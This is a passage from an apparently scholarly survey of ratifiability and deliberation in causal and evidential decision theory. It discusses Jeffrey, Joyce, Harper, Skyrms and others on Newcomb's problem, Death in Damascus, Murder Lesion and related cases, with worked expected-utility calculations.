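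If the smoker learned which gene variant she has, her probability of continuing would move to 0.9 or 0.5, never close to 0 or 1. Jeffrey concludes that continuing and quitting are not options for her. In his view, her genes have committed her to one of two gambles, and she is trying to discover how her mind "is already made up". He says much the same of two prisoners who think alike. Each only seems undecided about what to do, and actually lacks knowledge of what is moving her. Even so, he thinks the smoker would be foolish to quit. This advice is odd because, on his account, she has no decision to make.

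Jeffrey's account of causal belief also has trouble with Newcomb's problem. Someone may be confident that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, and stay confident of this however her own inclinations change. Her probabilities for the predictions given each act are then constant, so by Jeffrey's test she treats her choice as promoting the prediction. She would deny this, because the predictor has already made the prediction. In the nice demon case, coherence forces the agent to keep these probabilities constant, even though she cannot influence the demon's prediction.

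### Joyce on freedom and belief

Joyce's 2007 reply takes Jeffrey's complaint to be that agents in Newcomb problems have so much evidence about how their acts correlate with the states that they cannot regard themselves as choosing freely. He answers that a deliberating agent can create new evidence about her own acts, and that this evidence outweighs the old correlations. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes the principle behind this answer, which Joyce calls the evidential autonomy thesis. The thesis is that someone who sees her choice as free does not have to make her beliefs about what she will do fit the evidence she had beforehand.

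Joyce bases this on an idea he shares with the philosopher David Velleman, that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling. As you compare the acts, you grow more confident that you are deciding to take both boxes whenever taking both looks better. Because you also believe that deciding on an act will cause you to perform it, each rise in confidence gives you evidence that you will take both. You have finished deliberating when you are certain.

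In the 99% case, you begin at even odds because the record of other people supports them. You then notice that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever the box contains, and you become sure that you will take both. If you keep *p* and *p′* fixed, *q* rises from 0.99 to 1. This doesn't contradict the record, which shows how often people who face an empty box take both, because you now know something about yourself that the record left out.

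Joyce restricts the thesis to acts that you are deliberating about now and whose performance you think depends only on what you decide. Joyce can therefore agree with Jeffrey about the smoker. Jeffrey makes her predicament believable by describing someone who has "quit" many times, through cycles of temptation, resolution and betrayal, so she has good reason to doubt that deciding to quit would make her quit. That doubt is what makes this Jeffrey's most persuasive example, but it is absent from Newcomb's problem, as Jeffrey admits when he writes that "surely you can reach out and take both boxes".

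Some philosophers would reject Joyce's account because they deny that you can have a probability for an act while deciding whether to perform it. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. One argument for it comes from Frank Ramsey's method of measuring belief by bets. If someone offers you $10,000 to take one box, hoping to find out how confident you are that you will, the offer adds $10,000 to the value of taking one box. Your response therefore shows what you want, not what you expected to do. Joyce accepts this point about bets, but he thinks it shows only that such probabilities are hard to measure.

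Liu and Price argue that the dispute is largely verbal. What Joyce calls a self-fulfilling belief is close to what Ramsey would call an intention, and both sides agree that earlier evidence about what you are likely to do does not constrain it. This seems right about Levi and Joyce, but neither way of talking helps Jeffrey. If you have no probability for taking both boxes, you have no *q* to put into the formula for the odds. If you do have one, you can change it by deliberating. Jeffrey could hardly say that you have none, since his system assigns probabilities to acts.

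Liu and Price find a gap in Joyce's explanation of why a deliberating agent may ignore predictions of her own act. Suppose a coin has "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up makes itself true, but that doesn't entitle anyone to ignore evidence that the coin is biased. Self-fulfilment therefore can't be the whole source of the agent's freedom to ignore predictions. Liu and Price trace it instead to what Richard Moran calls transparency. If you ask yourself whether you believe that it is raining, you normally think about the weather, not your state of mind. Similarly, when you ask what you are going to do, you think about what is worth doing. On this account, a deliberating agent has stopped treating her act as something to predict, which is a stronger claim than Joyce's that she may ignore the predictions.

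Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, thinks the problem is more than verbal. Her objection to Joyce's view, and to similar views held by Velleman and Jenann Ismael, is that knowing a belief would be justified once you had formed it does not justify you in forming it. In her example, a boy called Carlo gets whatever present he believes he will get, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. He has evidence that whichever belief he forms will come true. But before he forms one, he has no more reason to believe he will get a toy bear than any other present.

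Joyce's agent, unlike Carlo, lets her confidence follow the merits of her options. But merits are reasons to act, and Fernandes points out that a desire does not justify a belief formed on its basis. Joyce has the agent's confidence rise by degrees, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the evidence for each rise arrives only with the rise itself. Fernandes also argues that a self-fulfilling belief need not feel like a free choice. Suppose Tamsin's partner tells her that she will decide to go to bed. If she believes him, her belief may cause her to go to bed just as a decision would, even though she formed it from ordinary evidence. Fernandes suspects that these accounts tacitly depend on an ability to believe things at will, which is at least as puzzling as the freedom they are meant to explain.

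Fernandes's objections count against Joyce's explanation of why a deliberating agent is free, but they do not support Jeffrey's conclusion. She prefers the view that we seem free partly because we don't yet know what we will decide. This view requires only that our beliefs leave each option open as a serious possibility. An agent who thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both meets that requirement.

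## Ratifiability in causal accounts of deliberation

While Jeffrey was giving up his rule, defenders of CDT were finding that they needed ratifiability for problems in which, unlike Newcomb's, no act still has the highest U once the agent has decided on it.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper published the standard example in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow. Death chose the place weeks ago, based on a very reliable prediction of where the man would be. The man can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo. Whichever city he decides on, his decision is strong evidence that the appointment is there, so the other city looks better.

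Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, took Jeffrey's idea to be about this kind of instability. He measured ratifiability by U, as Skyrms's definition later did. His rule is to choose the ratifiable act with the highest U, so an act with the highest U of all is ruled out if it isn't ratifiable. Harper thinks this is right because committing to an unratifiable act gives the agent evidence that the commitment is irrational.

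Neither city passes the test, so Harper recommends tossing a coin. He assumes that Death can foresee the toss but not how the coin will land. Suppose that meeting Death is worth −100 and escaping is worth 0. If the man has chosen to toss a fair coin, then going to Damascus, going to Aleppo and tossing the coin are each worth −50, so the toss is ratifiable. Game theorists likewise use such "mixed strategies" to find an equilibrium where no single move would be stable.

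### Deliberation in steps

Skyrms modelled how an agent might reach a stable decision. At each step she calculates the U of every act and the average of these values, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to perform each act. She then becomes more confident that she will perform the acts whose U is above this average, and less confident that she will perform those below it. This changes her opinions about the states, so she calculates U again. When further thought changes nothing, she has reached a deliberational equilibrium.

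Joyce illustrates the model with this update rule, on a scale where the worst outcome is worth zero:

new P(A) = old P(A) × U(A) / average U

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, an agent who starts at even odds gives the million a probability of 0.5. Her causal expected utility, U, is $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, and the average is $500,500. Her probability of taking both boxes therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.5005. That makes the million slightly less likely and lowers both values of U, but taking both is still worth $1,000 more. After about 700 steps she is 99% sure that she will take both, and in the limit she is certain, with U at $10,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

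In Newcomb's problem, one act dominates, so an agent's opinions about what she will do make no difference to what she should do. She could stop deliberating at any step and reach the same verdict, which means ratifiability adds nothing. Joyce thinks this has misled people into concluding that such opinions never matter.

An agent's opinions change as she deliberates, and Fusco (2023) uses this in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* to answer an argument by Adam Elga. Elga had argued that a causal decision theorist cannot both bet on well-supported deterministic laws of nature and take the equivalent of two boxes in a Newcomb problem built from those laws. His proof assumes that she has the same probabilities in both problems. Fusco replies that deliberating about different problems can leave her with different probabilities, even if she started with the same ones.

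### Murder Lesion

Ratifiability does matter in a case that Andy Egan published in 2007 as a counterexample to CDT. In Joyce's version, you are aiming a gun at King Alfred. If you kill him, a golden age will follow, but if you shoot and miss, he will have you tortured. You belong to a population in which 30% of people have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they always miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% have the nerve to shoot, compared with only 10% of those without it, who never miss.

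| | You have the lesion | You don't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −10 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

At first, the probability that you have the lesion is 0.3. U is therefore 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4 for shooting and 0 for refraining. But most people who shoot have the lesion. The population figures make its probability 0.75 given that you shoot and 0.125 given that you refrain, which has the following results:

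| Supposed decision | P(lesion) | U of shooting | U of refraining | Is the decision causally ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | 0.75 | −5 | 0 | No |
| Refrain | 0.125 | 7.5 | 0 | No |

Adding 10 to every payoff before applying the update rule makes the worst outcome worth zero. Shooting is then worth 14, refraining 10 and the average 11.12, so your probability of shooting rises from 0.28 to 0.35. If the lesion's probability stays at 0.75 given that you shoot and 0.125 given that you refrain, its overall probability also rises to about 0.35. On the original scale, the U of shooting falls from 4 to 3.1. After another step, your probability of shooting is 0.42 and the U of shooting is 2.3. The process stops only when shooting and refraining are equally good, which happens when the probability of the lesion is 0.5.

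How likely you then think you are to shoot depends on what you held fixed. Joyce calls the method just described "free" updating, and it ends with a 0.6 probability of shooting, since 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5. You conclude that you are more likely to shoot than other people, whether or not you have the lesion. In "constrained" updating, you assume that you are typical, so you keep the probability of shooting at 0.7 if you have the lesion and 0.1 if you don't. You then end with a 0.4 probability of shooting.

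Joyce leaned towards constrained updating in 2009, but admitted he had no principled argument for it. Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, points out a difficulty. If the payoffs are changed so that shooting is better than refraining even if you miss, you should become certain that you will shoot, just as you become certain of taking both boxes. But under constrained updating with the 2009 figures, you can never be more than 70% sure, even though you know that shooting is best. Such doubt makes sense for someone like Jeffrey's smoker, who doubts that her decisions control what she does, but not for someone who thinks she is free to shoot.

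### Joyce's conditions for acting on U

Egan concludes from the case that CDT requires you to shoot, because shooting has a U of 4 and refraining has a U of 0, and that CDT is wrong to require this, because only refraining is rational. Joyce rejects both conclusions. He agrees that you should always *evaluate* your acts by their current U, but he sets two conditions for *acting* on the result. You must have used all the freely available evidence about what your acts would cause, and you must be able to believe, given these values of U, that you will probably do what is rational.

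Joyce compares someone who shoots straight away to a blackjack player who has not yet looked at her face-down card. She can work out from the visible cards that asking for another is the better bet, but it would be foolish to act on this when she could look at her own card for free. In Murder Lesion, you also have free evidence, because the fact that shooting currently has the higher U suggests that you will shoot, and so that you have the lesion.

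The initial opinions also fail the second condition. Shooting has the higher U, but you are only 28% likely to do it, so you must expect to act irrationally. Shooting has the higher U only while your probability of shooting is below 0.6, or 0.4 with constrained updating, and refraining does only while that probability is above the same figure. Further thought therefore cannot make you confident that you will do the better act. You can satisfy both conditions only at the equilibrium, where shooting and refraining are both worth 0. According to Joyce, you may then "pick" either act, which means choosing it without a reason to prefer it to the other. In his view, the equilibrium probability of 0.6 or 0.4 measures how strongly you lean towards shooting, and you have no duty to follow it.

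On this account, ratifiability is a by-product of deliberating fully. If you end up certain that you will perform one act, supposing that you have chosen it changes none of your opinions. The act already has the highest U, so it is ratifiable. Skyrms proves a similar result: if an agent knows in advance that she will take in some evidence and then maximise U, and knows how she would break any tie, she can already be sure that she will choose a ratifiable act. Joyce's agent only has to maximise U after taking in all her evidence, whereas Jeffrey had made ratifiability a separate test.

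Joyce goes further and says that a separate test would count the same consideration twice. Your current U for shooting is an average of the values it would have after each decision, weighted by how likely you are to make that decision. At the start this is 0.28 × (−5) + 0.72 × 7.5 = 4. At the equilibrium with free updating it is 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 7.5 = 0. Both figures already include the bad news you would get by deciding to shoot. But the argument assumes that U is the right measure of what to choose, which Harper denies when the act with the highest U is unstable.

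### Whether only refraining is rational

Many people share Egan's feeling that you should not shoot. EDT also implies that you should not, because the V of shooting is −5. Egan's own reason is that it is irrational to choose an act you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome.

Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, thinks this intuition comes from stopping the deliberation after one step. You notice that you prefer to shoot, infer that you probably have the lesion, and conclude that you should refrain. But if you take one more step, your preference for refraining suggests that you don't have the lesion, so shooting looks better again, and Egan gives no reason to stop before that step.

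Joyce adds that people tend to favour whatever looks like the status quo. In one version he describes, Alfred is on his way to murder ten innocent people and you can save them by killing him. This change only subtracts the same amount from every payoff, but it makes some people less comfortable about refraining. You will regret either act once you have settled on it. Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational person should never be able to foresee such regret, but Joyce disagrees. At the equilibrium you are only 50% confident that you have the lesion, and so only 50% confident that regret about shooting would be justified.

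Joyce's position is hardest to accept when the correlation is very strong. Suppose that at the equilibrium 99.9% of people with the lesion shoot and only 0.1% of people without it do. Joyce still says that you may shoot, even though once you decide to, you will be 99.9% sure you will miss. He replies that people who refrain almost always pass up a very good opportunity. This reply is consistent with two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, since two-boxers are equally unmoved by how rich one-boxers are. Anyone who finds it incredible probably disagrees with CDT itself, not just with Joyce's account of deliberation.

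Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that risk aversion explains some of these intuitions. He uses a theory of Lara Buchak's in which a cautious agent discounts her chance of doing better than the worst outcome, for example by squaring it. Solomon doesn't discuss Murder Lesion, but if we apply the squaring rule there, your initial 0.7 chance of being free of the lesion counts as 0.49, so shooting is worth −10 + 20 × 0.49 = −0.2. With free updating, the equilibrium probability of shooting falls from 0.6 to about 0.27. A cautious causal decision theorist would therefore lean strongly towards refraining, though she could still permissibly shoot.

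Solomon's main example is the Frustrater, a case from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. You may take an envelope containing $40, or one of two boxes that contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor has put the $100 in box B if he expected you to take box A, and in box A if he expected you to take box B. If he expected you to take the envelope, he has put $50 in each box. Spencer and Wells think you should take the envelope, since people who take a box usually find it empty. But the U of the two boxes always adds up to $100, so at least one box is always worth more than the envelope, and your probability of taking the envelope falls to zero as you deliberate. With the squared chances and a 90% reliable predictor, however, Solomon finds an equilibrium in which you are about 85% likely to take the envelope.

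Armendt also disagrees with Joyce about whether CDT needs the requirement to use all free evidence. Joyce thinks the requirement was always part of the theory. Armendt thinks an agent who runs out of time and acts on her current U has applied the theory correctly, even if she is far from an equilibrium. This makes little difference in practice, because Joyce's requirement covers only free evidence and further thought usually isn't free. Armendt advises someone who recognises an unstable problem of this kind to "just pick".

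### When ratifiability gives bad advice

In 1984 Skyrms gave an example in which the only ratifiable act is plainly a bad one. You choose one of three shells and keep what is under it. A very good predictor has arranged the money as follows:

| | Predicted shell 1 | Predicted shell 2 | Predicted shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Take shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Take shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

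If you decide on shell 2, you will wish you had taken shell 3, and vice versa. Only shell 1 is ratifiable, but it gets you ten cents, while either of the others almost certainly gets you at least $10. Harper calculates that one of the other shells has a higher U than shell 1 unless you are more than about 99.86% sure that the predictor expected you to take shell 1.

Harper's answer is again to randomise. If you take shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3, and your opinions about the prediction match those odds, shells 2 and 3 are both worth $73.33. The mixture is therefore ratifiable, and it is far better than ten cents. But this works only if randomising is free. If it costs even one cent, then once you have decided to randomise, you would do better to take shell 2 outright. Shell 1 is then the only ratifiable act again, so Harper's rule requires you to settle for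 ten cents.

Halpern proves that a ratifiable act always exists if randomising carries no penalty and gives no evidence about the states beyond what the acts in the mixture would give. Both conditions can fail. In one of his examples, a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, he expects you not to take, but always uses the red box if he expects you to randomise. If you decide to take either box, you would rather take the other, and if you decide to randomise, you would rather take the red box, so no act is ratifiable. Harper calls problems without a ratifiable act "genuinely pathological" and does not mind if CDT gives no recommendation in them. Halpern replies that there is nothing pathological about a penalty for randomising, because randomising takes mental effort.

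If an agent foresees that no decision will be ratifiable, Skyrms advises ignoring ratifiability and maximising current U. Joyce's account also handles the shell example, because deliberation from any ordinary starting point leads to an equilibrium between shells 2 and 3, and the agent may then pick either. The example therefore counts heavily against Harper's requirement but not against Joyce's use of equilibrium.

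Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, tries to save the requirement by changing what counts as an option. He suggests that we really choose between states of mind, including indecision. Being undecided between shells 2 and 3 is then a ratifiable option. But he admits he isn't sure what to say if someone punishes the agent for being undecided, which is Halpern's problem again.

### Where deliberation starts and how it moves

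Schwarz also has doubts about Skyrms's model. He asks why, when you discover that one act has a higher U, it is rational to become slightly more confident that you will perform it, and by how much. Joyce answers the first question with his account of self-fulfilling beliefs. He has no precise answer to the second, but he doesn't need one in Murder Lesion, because any rule that gradually favours better-than-average acts stops at the same probability for the lesion.

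The details and starting point of deliberation matter more when there are several equilibria. In *More decision theory stuff*, Pruss (2025) describes a predictor who puts $100 in whichever of two boxes he expects you to take. If you have evidence that you are 75% likely to take box A, CDT favours box A. This is harmless, because box B would have done just as well. But in the nice demon case, the rewards are unequal. Someone who starts out 90% sure she will choose Act 1 becomes certain of it and gets 1, whereas an agent who started out sure of Act 2 would have got 2. Both acts are ratifiable, so the ratifiability test does not help her choose between them.

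One could tell her to go directly to the best equilibrium. Schwarz considers a rule like this, which tells her to choose the ratifiable option with the highest U given that she chooses it. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) uses a similar method for a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent also bets on whether the prediction is right, and the predictor simulates her thinking. It discards equilibria that a small change of opinion would upset, then adopts the remaining one with the highest U. In that problem, the method leads to taking one box and betting that the predictor is right, as EDT does.

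But as Skyrms notes, the U of an act given that one performs it is its V, so choosing between ratifiable acts in this way means maximising V among them. Fusco (2025), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, finds a related overlap in versions of CDT that use counterfactuals. Once an agent conditions on performing an act, her probabilities for what would happen if she performed it equal the ordinary conditional probabilities that EDT uses. In Murder Lesion, for example, your confidence that you would hit Alfred if you shot falls from 70% to 25% once you learn that you are going to shoot.

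A causal decision theorist can accept this overlap for the act she chooses, because she still judges the alternatives by the same opinions about the states. Using V to choose between equilibria is harder for her to justify. In the nice demon case, the agent would move from Act 1 to Act 2 because people who perform Act 2 get more, although she is 90% sure that the demon has already set up the reward for Act 1. Schwarz recognises that such a leap is not a response to evidence. A causal decision theorist who keeps to the evidence has to accept that two agents with the same desires and options may rationally end up with different rewards because they began with different expectations about themselves.
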